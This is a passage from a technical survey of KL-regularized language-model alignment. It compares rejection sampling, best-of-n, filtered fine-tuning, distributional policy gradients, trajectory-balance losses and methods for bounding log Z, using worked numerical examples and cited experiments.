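The average number of draws per accepted response rises as β falls, to 7.1 at β = 0.5 and 10.0 at β = 0.1. It levels off there because the sampler then accepts almost only the third response, which has a reference probability of 0.1. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the upper limit is likewise one divided by the reference policy's success rate. A finely graded reward may have no useful limit. If the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the acceptance rate is about β, so β = 0.001 requires about 1,000 draws.

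The sampler also needs the value of r_max. This is easy to find for an automatic check, but with a learned reward model the user has to guess a ceiling. Guessing too high doesn't change the result but requires more draws. At β = 0.1, a ceiling that is 0.5 too high multiplies the number of draws by e^5 ≈ 148. If the guess is too low, the result changes because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. With a ceiling of 1 in the example at β = 1, the sampler always accepts both the second and the third response and produces (0.462, 0.359, 0.179), which is the tilted distribution for a reward capped at 1.

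### A limited number of draws

A user with a budget of n draws needs a rule for the case where the sampler rejects all of them. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, propose adding to each draw's r/β an independent random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and returning the draw with the largest sum. They prove that the output distribution is exactly

(1 − ρⁿ) · π* + ρⁿ · Q,

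where ρ is the probability of rejecting a single draw and Q is some other distribution. The exponential number lifts a response's sum to r_max/β or above with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which is the acceptance probability from before. In the example at β = 1, 15 draws give π* a weight above 99%.

In *Uniform Race*, Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) divide each draw's exp(r/β) by a separate uniform random number between 0 and 1 and return the draw with the largest result. Taking logarithms shows that this is the same rule. They prove that the total variation distance between its output distribution and π* is at most ρⁿ, and that no rule that returns one of the n draws has a better worst-case guarantee over all problems with the same minimum acceptance rate.

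An older rule, soft best-of-n, selects one of the n draws with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It also approaches π*, but the upper bound on its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. For a problem with three responses and an acceptance rate of 25%, Liu and colleagues computed a forward KL divergence after ten draws of 0.0062 nats for soft best-of-n and 0.0004 nats for their rule.

Liu and colleagues also applied their rule to single reasoning steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model proposed the steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model helped to score them. With 16 candidates per step, this took 39% less computation than the same system with soft best-of-n, and accuracy on mathematics and science questions was about the same (59.7% compared with 60.1%). Selecting step by step avoids the low acceptance rates of whole responses, but it loses the guarantee, because tilted steps combine into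 π* only if the score of each step acts as a soft value.

### Training on the responses that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards responses that score below a threshold and trains on the rest by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary supervised training. STaR and ReST-EM keep solutions that reach the correct answer, and RAFT keeps the highest-ranked responses.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood training on responses y drawn from a sampler q, with weights w(y) in the loss, fits the distribution proportional to q(y) · w(y). When the samples come from the reference policy, filtering gives a weight of 1 to responses that pass and 0 to the rest, so its target is the reference policy conditioned on passing. Only weights proportional to exp(r/β) would make the target π*, the KL-regularized optimum.

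For a reward of 0 or 1, the filtered target is the limit of π* as β goes to zero. At a finite β, π* also gives some probability to incorrect responses. Restricting π* to a set S and renormalizing creates a shortfall of exactly β · log(1/π*(S)). For a prompt with a reference success rate of 0.2, the filtered target's shortfall is 0.905 at β = 1, far above the reference policy's 0.095, but falls to 0.00002 at β = 0.1. At the small values of β common in practice, filtering on correctness therefore has almost the same target as the regularized objective, unless correct responses are extremely rare.

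With graded rewards, the target may not be a tilted distribution. If a developer keeps only responses with a reward of at least 1 in the running example, the target is (0, 0.667, 0.333). This is not a tilted distribution of the original reward for any β, because the second response is still twice as likely as the third despite its lower reward. The target's shortfall at β = 1 is 0.555, about twice that of the untrained reference policy. Using the raw rewards as weights gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is not a tilted distribution either.

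The formula for restricting π* to a set also gives the minimum shortfall from training on a finite dataset. Shu and colleagues show that a policy limited to the stored responses S falls short of the optimum by at least β · log(1/π*(S)), whatever weights the developer chooses and however long training lasts. In the example, ten draws miss the third response 35% of the time. When they do, the shortfall is at least 0.466 at β = 1 and 0.931 at β = 0.1. A language model can generalize to responses outside its training data, but the data don't determine how much probability those responses should have.

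Filtering also changes how much weight each prompt gets in training. If a developer samples the same number of responses to every prompt and keeps all the correct ones, a prompt with a 90% success rate contributes nine times as many examples as one with a 10% success rate. This makes no difference to a policy that can fit every prompt exactly, but a policy with limited capacity will fit the easy prompts best.

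### Where repeated rounds end

Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling each round from the latest model. With a reward of 0 or 1 and exact fitting, a second round changes nothing because every response already earns a reward of 1. In practice, each round fits a finite sample, so the relative probabilities of correct responses drift at random. Suppose each round keeps N responses to a prompt and the new policy reproduces their frequencies exactly. The probability that two draws from the policy differ is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. With N = 50, it halves about every 34 rounds, even though all correct responses earn the same reward. A language model that generalizes between responses will not follow this rate exactly.

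*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes repeated training with probabilistic selection. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains on the picks. As K grows, the effect of one round approaches multiplying the model's probabilities by exp(r) and rescaling them. In that limit, t rounds produce the tilted distribution with β = 1/t, so the number of rounds determines the strength of regularization, as it does with reference resets.

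Each round shifts the model less when K is small. In the running example, one round with K = 2 gives (0.582, 0.255, 0.163), whereas the limit for large K is (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). However, repeated rounds converge to the same distribution for every K of at least 2. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this limit is the original distribution conditioned on the highest reward, provided that the original model gives such responses positive probability. A single round of filtering that kept only the highest-reward responses would produce the same distribution.

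Mixing samples from the original model into every round prevents this. If the ratio λ of curated to original samples is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), which is 0.69 nats for K = 2 and λ = ½. The expected value of exp(r) still rises above its starting level.

The mixture does not converge to π*, though. For large K, its fixed point is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − exp(r(y))) for some constant Λ. This has the same form as the optimum under a forward KL penalty, with exp(r) in place of r, so the original data act as a different regularizer from the reverse KL penalty in J. In the example, equal parts of original and curated data lead to (0.398, 0.149, 0.453), which has a shortfall of 0.045 at β = 1.

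Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator they had trained on CIFAR-10. When the reward favored images that a classifier recognized as airplanes, almost all of the generator's output was airplanes after ten rounds of curated retraining. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the proportions of the ten classes grew increasingly unequal. The proportions stayed roughly equal when original images made up two thirds of the training data, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

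A developer can draw new samples from the current policy π_t in each round and keep the same target distribution by weighting each sample y by exp(r(y)/β) · π_ref(y)/π_t(y), as Shu and colleagues show. Without the factor π_ref(y)/π_t(y), each round tilts the target further toward high-reward outputs.

### The distribution of best-of-n

Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. When all rewards differ, best-of-n returns y with probability

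F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The probability that the best of n draws scores exactly r(y) is the probability that all n score at most r(y) minus the probability that all of them score less. For n = 2 in the running example, the selection probabilities are 0.7² = 0.49 for the first response, 0.9² − 0.7² = 0.32 for the second and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the third.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers had stated this formula as the exact value. If the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much smaller than 1, which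 is plausible for long texts. In other cases, it overstates the divergence, so a plot of reward against KL that uses it makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. Raising the third response's reward from 2 to 20 would transform π* but leave best-of-n unchanged. To judge how close best-of-n comes to any tilted distribution, we can compare it with the one that has the same expected reward, which is also the closest in reverse KL divergence:

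| n | Best-of-n probabilities | KL from reference | log n − (n − 1)/n | β of the closest tilt | KL from the closest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.490, 0.320, 0.190) | 0.098 | 0.193 | 1.84 | 0.011 |
| 3 | (0.343, 0.386, 0.271) | 0.279 | 0.432 | 1.14 | 0.030 |
| 10 | (0.028, 0.320, 0.651) | 1.281 | 1.403 | 0.50 | 0.068 |

For β = 1, the best choice is n = 3, with a shortfall of 0.036, compared with 0.082 for n = 2 and 0.342 for n = 10. The best n depends on β. As n goes to infinity, best-of-n always returns a response with the top reward, as π* does when β goes to 0. Huang and colleagues note that the probability of missing such a response is at most C/n, where C is the reference policy's coverage constant.

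With a reward of 0 or 1 and random tie-breaking, best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution, because it preserves the relative probabilities among correct responses and among incorrect ones. As with GRPO's standardized rewards, however, no single β describes the policy on all prompts. For n = 10, the effective β is 0.43 at a reference success rate of 1%, 0.29 at 20% and 0.07 at 80%, so the regularization is weakest on easy prompts.

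### When best-of-n and the tilt agree

If no single response has much probability, the best-of-n distribution is approximately n · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1). This is a tilted distribution with log F(y) as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the KL coefficient, so it matches the tilted distribution for the actual reward when r(y) equals β(n − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when independent draws always have different rewards. The reward must then fall below its maximum by an exponentially distributed amount with mean β(n − 1). A finite set of responses with different rewards cannot meet the condition exactly but can come very close. For d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the same logarithmic curve, the KL divergence is about n/(8(n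 − 2)d²) when n is at least 4. With n = 10 and 1,000 responses, this is about 2 × 10^(−7) nats.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution for long responses. They assume that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. For responses of m tokens, they set n = e^(mδ) and use the tilted distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is mδ. The KL divergence between best-of-n and this tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and the reward is a sum over neighboring contexts.

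This is weaker than convergence of the distributions, because the divergence per token can vanish while the total keeps growing. The theorem also requires the number of draws, n, to grow exponentially with the length. For 500 tokens, n is about 148 when δ = 0.01 and about 5 × 10^21 when δ = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no assumptions about tokens. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is no larger than a tilted distribution's, and its expected reward is lower by at most ε, then its reverse KL divergence from that tilt is at most ε/β. Matching a tilt's reward at the same KL is therefore strong evidence that a policy is close to the tilt, provided β is not too small. In their numerical tests with random reference policies and rewards, the divergence was at most 0.01 nats for more than 1,000 possible responses and every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses,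 it was below 0.5 nats.

Another way to compare the two distributions is to replace each reward with its percentile among the reference policy's responses. A policy's expected percentile is then essentially its win rate against the reference. Beirami and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gui and colleagues that best-of-n has nearly the best possible win rate for its KL when every response is very unlikely. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so best-of-n's distance from the closest tilt is easy to calculate. It is largest at n = 3, at 0.023 nats, and falls to 0.005 nats at n = 10.

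A random number of draws brings it closer still. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced Best-of-Poisson, which takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws with mean μ and returns the best. Averaging over the number of draws turns the powers of the percentile u into an exponential, and the density of the selected percentile becomes

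(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

A tilted distribution would have only an exponential in u, without the factor μu + 1. Khalaf and colleagues computed the KL divergence from the reference for Best-of-Poisson and for the tilt with the same expected reward, and the two differed by at most 0.007 nats for every μ. Because the expected rewards are equal, this difference is also the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilt.

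The Best-of-Poisson result assumes evenly spread rewards. This assumption is described as mild because a transformation can always produce such rewards, but the transformation changes the reward and therefore π*. Best-of-Poisson is close to the optimum for reward percentiles, which may be far from the optimum for the raw scores that PPO or DPO would use.

### Training a model on selected samples

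Best-of-n selection needs many draws for each answer, so some developers train a model to give a similar answer in one draw. *TreeBoN* (2024) lists work by Amini, Sessa, Gui and their colleagues on reproducing best-of-n this way, and Llama 2's developers also fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs. A model that copied best-of-n perfectly would still be as far from π* as best-of-n is. An imperfect copy adds errors from finite samples, limited model capacity and incomplete training.

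Supervised training on samples from π* minimizes the forward KL divergence, but the shortfall depends on the reverse KL divergence. A small training error can therefore accompany a large shortfall. Suppose the copy assigns 1% of its probability to faulty responses whose total probability under π* is e^(−100), and is otherwise perfect. The forward divergence is 0.01 nats, but the reverse divergence is 0.94 nats.

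Selected samples can also serve as preference pairs. Statistical rejection sampling optimization (2023) draws responses from the reference policy, uses rejection sampling with a learned reward model to approximate samples from π*, and then trains on labeled pairs of them. Under DPO's ideal conditions, the source of the pairs does not change the minimizer, but it matters when the policy class does not contain π*. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, pairs from π* itself, which perfect rejection sampling would supply, lead to a shortfall of 0.181 at β = 1, compared with 0.200 for pairs from the reference policy and 0.157 for pairs from the current policy.

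Rejection sampling can also start from a trained model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose outputs for experts to label when the reward comes from an unreliable automatic judge. The method samples from a model trained on the judge's scores and is more likely to accept responses that the model rarely gives. The accepted samples follow an "envelope", which weights each response by the highest probability it would have under the tilted distribution for any reward close to the judge's. The method therefore deliberately samples more widely than π*. Its theory assumes that training has already produced the exact tilt, and the rejection step does not correct a model that falls short of it.

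## Methods that train directly towards the target

Distribution matching starts from an explicit target distribution, whereas PPO, GRPO and DPO leave theirs implicit. The developer chooses an unnormalized target P(y), which is easy to compute for a finished response, and trains the policy to reproduce p(y) = P(y)/Z. With P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the target is π*.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, which also allows other targets. This adds less freedom than it seems to, because any target P that covers the same responses as π_ref is the tilted distribution for the reward β · log(P(y)/π_ref(y)). The more important difference is how each method trains the policy towards its target.

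### Distributional policy gradients

The distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes the forward divergence KL(p ‖ π). Its gradient is −Σ p(y) · ∇log π(y). Nobody can sample from p directly, but sampling from the policy and weighting each response by p(y)/π(y) gives the same average:

∇KL(p ‖ π) = −(1/Z) · E[(P(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y)],

where the expectation is over responses from π. The factor 1/Z only rescales the step, so the update works without knowing Z. In the running example at β = 1, a policy that starts at the reference has weights P/π of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 for the three responses.

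All of these weights are positive, so each update raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled. At the target, where every weight equals Z, the updates still cancel only on average. Korbak and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the average weight, Z. The weights in the example become −0.98, 0.74 and 5.41, and at the target they are all zero. Z does not depend on the policy, so its estimate can use every sample since training began.

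An ordinary policy gradient multiplies ∇log π(y) by the reward. With a KL penalty, the multiplier is the regularized reward Q(y), which equals β · log(P(y)/π(y)). The two methods therefore use the same ratio:

| | Policy gradient with KL penalty | DPG |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of ∇log π(y) | β · log(P(y)/π(y)) | P(y)/π(y) |
| Usual baseline | the policy's current mean, which changes during training | Z, which is constant |
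| Multiplier at the target | β · log Z for every response | Z for every response |
| Divergence that the update reduces | reverse | forward |

Taking the logarithm makes a large difference for rare responses. For a tabular softmax policy, the exact DPG update to a response's logit is proportional to p(i) − π(i). It lacks the factor π(i) that made recovery from a coverage collapse so slow, so the logit of a good response still rises quickly when the policy gives that response almost no probability. However, estimates of this update from samples are very noisy. If the target gives a response probability 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, only about one sample in a million is that response, and it has a weight of 500,000 · Z.

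P(y)/π(y) takes the place of a reward in DPG's formula, but DPG does not maximize its expected value, which is ΣP(y) = Z for every policy. The full gradient of this expectation has a second term, because P(y)/π(y) itself changes with the policy, and that term exactly cancels the DPG update. With a KL penalty, the corresponding term averages to zero, which is why KL-regularized training can both maximize a reward and match a distribution.

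Maximizing P(y) itself gives a quite different result. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, tried this on GPT-2 with a target that required very positive text. All 10,000 sampled texts were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

The samples can also come from a separate model q, with weights P(y)/q(y). If q is the reference policy and the target favors rare responses, most samples are useless. Khalifa and colleagues therefore replace q with the current policy from time to time, but only when the policy is closer to the target than q is. They estimate both distances from the samples they already have:

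KL(p ‖ π) = (1/Z) · E[(P(y)/q(y)) · log(P(y)/π(y))] − log Z,

with the expectation over responses from q. The check keeps a policy that has got worse from supplying the next samples. They tested this "KL-adaptive" version on three words that appear in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. It converged faster than a fixed q, by a larger margin for the rarer words.

### How close DPG came on GPT-2

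The first experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and mostly tested 0/1 conditions, such as whether a text contains a particular word. The target was the reference policy conditioned on success, which is the limit of π* as β goes to zero. Across 17 such tasks, Khalifa and colleagues found that the forward divergence to the target fell steadily, but after 30,000 steps the policies still produced some texts that failed the condition.

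Korbak and colleagues later measured the effect of the baseline. Here are the final distances KL(p ‖ π), in nats, for their six tasks of this kind:

| Required in every text | Before training | DPG | DPG with baseline | Success rate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "amazing" | 6.02 | 2.57 | 2.10 | 69% |
| The word "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 3.22 | 2.21 | 77% |
| A science word | 2.79 | 2.27 | 1.78 | 54% |
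| A politics word | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.01 | 49% |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 60% |
| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 51% |

The baseline helped on all six, and on nine of ten tasks overall. It also allowed smaller batches. With 256 samples per batch, the version with a baseline reached a 50% success rate for "amazing" after a million samples, while plain DPG never reached it. (KL-penalized PPO ended farther from most of these targets, but its own objective has a different optimum.)

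None of the policies came very close to the target. Because the target contains only successful texts, the forward divergence can be split into two parts. If a policy succeeds with probability s, its failures account for exactly −log s of the divergence. For "amazing", that is 0.37 of the 2.10 nats. The other 1.73 nats come from wrong relative probabilities among texts that contain the word. This second part is larger in all six tasks, so most of the error would not show up in success rates alone.

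Khalifa and colleagues also found an obstacle besides noisy gradients. They drew a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are exact samples from the target. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,100 of these with ordinary supervised training. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56% of its texts, and further training raised the rate only by overfitting. Either there were too few examples, or GPT-2 small had trouble representing the condition.

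They also set targets for the whole distribution, such as making half of all generated biographies about women. The target multiplies π_ref by e^λ for biographies of women, with λ chosen to give 50%. The starting model wrote about women 7.4% of the time, so λ is about 2.5. KL-regularized training with a reward of 1 for biographies of women and β ≈ 0.4 would have the same optimum. DPG raised the share to about 36%, an obvious miss that adds only 0.04 nats to the forward divergence.

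### Choosing another divergence

The forward and reverse KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive one gradient for all of them:

∇D_f(π ‖ p) = E[f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇log π(y)].

Every member is zero at π = p and, in a policy class that contains p, has its minimum there. They differ in how hard they push on the way. After subtracting a constant where needed, the multipliers for a gradient step are:

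| Divergence | Multiplier | Response 1,000 times too rare | Response 1,000 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 999 | −0.999 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + p/π)/2) | 6.2 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |

One of their experiments fits the tilted distribution for a graded reward. The reward is the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability and β is 0.1, so the target weights each GPT-2 text by the tenth power of that probability. The reverse-KL variant, which is the usual KL-regularized policy gradient, did by far the best on reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences and had low entropy. The other three variants reduced all four divergences, and the Jensen–Shannon variant did best overall.

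The other three policies represent more of π*, but the reverse-KL policy would still score highest on the ordinary objective J, because the shortfall in J depends only on the reverse divergence.

Training to minimize the forward KL was often a poor way to reduce it. When the target required a particular word, the other variants ended with a lower forward KL than the variant trained to minimize it. Go and colleagues attribute this to noise from the very large weights in the forward KL objective.

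To separate training problems from limits of the model class, they also used as the target a pretrained model with the same architecture as the policy, so that the policy could match it exactly. The forward-KL variant still lagged. The reverse-KL variant lost entropy early but later recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Concentration on a few responses can therefore be temporary when the model class contains the target. In the sentiment task, by contrast, the variants ranked the same on reward and entropy from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

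### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

At the optimum, log π(y)/π_ref(y) equals r(y)/β − log Z. Another group of methods turns this equation into a squared loss:

(log Z_φ + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β)²,

where Z_φ is an estimate of Z that a small network can learn from the prompt. This is the trajectory balance loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which researchers developed for sampling molecules and other structured objects in proportion to a reward.

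If the loss is zero for every response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z_φ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so Z_φ = Z and π = π*. If the samples never include some responses, policies other than π* can also have zero loss. In the example at β = 1, if only the first two responses are sampled, the loss can be zero for any Z_φ of at least 1.244, and the third response gets the remaining probability. Fixing Z_φ at its true value of 1.983 gives the third response the correct probability of 0.373. With several unseen responses, fixing Z_φ would determine only their total probability.

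On fresh samples from the policy, minimizing this loss is equivalent to gradient ascent on J, as with least-squares fitting in online DPO. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) proves this equivalence for trajectory balance. An error in Z_φ only adds noise. So this kind of "distribution matching" has the same goal as correctly implemented KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Its main advantage is that it can also use old samples, because a response's target probability does not depend on which model wrote it.

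Several methods avoid learning Z or use the equation on other pieces of text:

- Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017 with an entropy bonus, applies the equation to parts of a sequence. With a KL penalty, the log-ratios between two prefixes must add up to the difference in their soft values, divided by β. Trajectory balance is the case that runs from the prompt to the finished response.
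- REBEL, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, subtracts the equations for two responses to the same prompt. Z cancels, as in DPO, but the method fits the difference in rewards directly instead of fitting preferences. Its reference is the latest policy.
- The recipe for Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (2025) also uses the latest policy as its reference and replaces β · log Z with the mean reward of the sampled responses. On fresh samples this substitution is harmless, since it only changes the baseline.
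- A\*-PO, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, estimates the prompt's value with β = 0.5 but fits the policy with β = 0.001. The mismatch is harmless for the same reason, because A\*-PO trains on new samples.

Another variant, VarGrad, estimates log Z as the batch average of r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The loss is then the sample variance of Q divided by β², so training with it already computes the variance that appears in Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall.

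### Recent methods for reasoning models

Since 2025, several papers have applied these ideas to mathematics and code. Besides FlowRL, their methods include PACED-RL (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Normalization*), TPO (Kaddour, 2026, *Target Policy Optimization*) and cross-behavior policy optimization, or CBPO (Cheng and colleagues). Of these methods, only CBPO targets a fixed reference policy tilted by the raw reward.

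| Method | Target | Reference | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | Tilt whose strength grows with response length | Fixed | Accuracy, diversity |
| PACED-RL | Tilt with β = 0.05 | Latest policy | Accuracy, pass@k |
| TPO | Tilt by standardized scores within each sampled group | Latest policy | Error rate, direction of updates |
| CBPO | π*, with an estimated Z | Fixed | Accuracy, pass@k |

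(Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.)

FlowRL starts from trajectory balance with β = 1/15. It standardizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and divides both log-probabilities by the response's length to keep gradients from exploding. Because of this division, the log-ratio at zero loss is the response's length times (r/β − log Z), rather than the r/β − log Z of the tilt that motivates the method. Suppose half of a group is correct, so the standardized rewards are 1 and −1, and the correct responses are equally often 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long. If those rewards stayed fixed, zero loss would make the long correct responses 1.56 times as likely, relative to the short ones, as they were under the reference. The probability of an incorrect 1,000-token response would fall by a factor of about e^30,000, which no training run comes close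 to reaching.

Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL achieved average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on six mathematics benchmarks, and produced more diverse solutions. Kim and colleagues did not find such an advantage in their runs, which limited responses to 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192. Across five benchmarks, FlowRL averaged 27.1% and GRPO 29.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while with the 7B model FlowRL averaged 36.5% and GRPO 37.2%. The benefit evidently depends on the setup, and these scores don't show which policy was closer to its target.

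PACED-RL replaces the fixed reference with the latest policy, so each step has a new target. It also uses β · log Z, with the learned Z, to estimate how often the policy solves each problem, and trains on problems with estimates near 50%. This estimate differs from the true success rate by β times the KL divergence from the old policy to the target. Kim and colleagues drop this term because it averaged less than 0.004 throughout training when they measured the divergence to the updated policy instead of the target.

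That measurement shows that each step covers little of the distance to the target. For a problem with a 50% success rate, reaching the target would make the term about 0.47, and the exact value of β · log Z would be 0.97 rather than 0.5. The success estimate is useful because the policy stays close to where it started and the learned Z adjusts to that policy. PACED-RL averaged 32.1% with the 1.5B model and 40.1% with the 7B model, ahead of GRPO and FlowRL. Selecting problems and replaying old solutions both contribute to these gains, and without replay the 1.5B model's average fell to 30.2%.

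TPO avoids Z by working only with the sampled group. It rescales the old policy's probabilities for the K responses to add up to 1, multiplies each by the exponential of its standardized score, and rescales again to get a target q. It then fits the policy's own rescaled probabilities to q by cross-entropy. The gradient for each response's log-probability is the difference between its rescaled probability and its target probability, so it vanishes when they match. Because the scores are standardized, how strongly q favors high-scoring responses depends on the group. If one of ten responses is correct, its probability relative to each of the others increases by a factor of about 28, but if five are correct, the factor for each relative to an incorrect one is only 7.4.

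Kaddour tested TPO on small problems with a very sparse reward. In one, a two-layer transformer had to produce ten binary tokens and earned a reward only if all ten were right. TPO's final error rate was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO and over 95% for PPO. TPO's error exceeded 99% when the target left out the old policy's probabilities. On simple bandit problems, the direction of TPO's updates agreed well with that of an exact gradient. This agreement does not measure the policy's distance from a tilted distribution, and there is no fixed tilted distribution to measure against because the reference changes at every step.

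CBPO keeps both the reference and the target fixed, so it can train on correct and incorrect solutions from a stronger model, responses from the reference policy, and everything the policy has generated during training. Qwen3-1.7B trained on all of these averaged 44.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, 2.3 percentage points more than with supervised training followed by DAPO. With only fresh samples, CBPO reached 41.8%, close to PPO's 41.3% and DAPO's 41.4%, as the shared gradient would lead us to expect. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the additional data.

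The estimate of Z matters more with old data, because the argument that errors in Z only add noise applies only to fresh samples. Suppose we fit the running example at β = 1 to responses from the reference policy, but with Z fixed at 1.5 instead of 1.983. The best fit is about (0.421, 0.284, 0.296), while the optimum is (0.353, 0.274, 0.373), and the shortfall is 0.015. The third response loses the most probability because it is rare in the data, so fitting it poorly adds little to the loss. CBPO runs this risk because its estimate of log Z is too low on average.

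## Experiments that measure the distance to the target

Measuring how far a trained policy is from π* requires log Z, which nobody can compute exactly for ordinary text. The formula for π* gives the distance in each direction:

KL(π ‖ π*) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] + log Z

KL(π* ‖ π) = E_π*[r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] − log Z

The subscripts show which distribution the responses are sampled from. If we know log Z, we can estimate the reverse divergence from samples of the policy, but estimating the forward divergence requires samples from π*. An error in log Z raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. It also does not change the ranking of policies that have the same target.

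### Lower and upper bounds on log Z

Importance sampling estimates Z by drawing K responses from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is easy to sample and covers every response, such as the reference policy. Each response gets the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/q(y).

The average weight, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z. Its logarithm is too low on average, so averaging log Ẑ over many repetitions gives a lower bound on log Z. When K = 1 and q is the trained policy, this bound is J(π)/β, which is below log Z by exactly KL(π ‖ π*).

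If one of the K responses is replaced with an exact sample from π*, the average of log Ẑ is an upper bound on log Z. Ordinary draws from q tend to miss the rare responses that contribute most to Z, and a sample from π* is likely to be one of them, so including it raises the estimate. The bound can be proved by placing the exact sample at a random position among the K. Any particular list of responses is then Ẑ/Z times as likely as it would be if all K came from q. The average of log(Ẑ/Z) over such lists is therefore a KL divergence between the two ways of drawing a list, which cannot be negative. This guarantee fails if the replacement comes from a distribution that only resembles π*.

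In the running example, with the reference policy as the proposal, the bounds close quickly:

| K | Bounds at β = 1 (log Z = 0.684) | Bounds at β = 0.1 (log Z = 17.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 to 1.020 | 4.00 to 20.00 |
| 2 | 0.499 to 0.882 | 6.68 to 19.38 |
| 100 | 0.680 to 0.689 | 17.65 to 17.74 |

Exact samples are available in some useful cases. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced a version of these bounds for language models in 2024, mostly used the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the reward, with β = 1. Rejection sampling then accepts each response with a probability equal to the classifier's. They also studied infilling, where the model writes a passage that has to fit a given continuation. If the model writes the passage and the continuation together, and the continuation is then treated as given, the passage is an exact sample from the target for that continuation.

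### Working through a response token by token

Importance sampling on whole responses wastes most of its draws when good responses are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo instead drops unpromising responses while they are still incomplete. It keeps K partial responses and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial response by one token drawn from the proposal.
2. Weight each one by how much the new token improved its prospects, according to a learned "twist function".
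3. Draw K partial responses from this set in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

The product of the average weights from all the steps is an estimate of Z. The estimate is right on average even with poor twist functions, because the last step uses the actual reward. The ideal twist function is exp(V/β), where V is the soft value. For the upper bound, one exact sample stays in the set from the first token to the last.

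Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The target was the model's own distribution over 10-token continuations, restricted to those that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such continuation by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling from the untrained model generally found none, so its lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal eventually produced tight bounds. When the twist functions also guided the choice of each token, the bounds became tight at a K orders of magnitude smaller, and copying and dropping partial responses made no further difference.

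### PPO and DPG on small models

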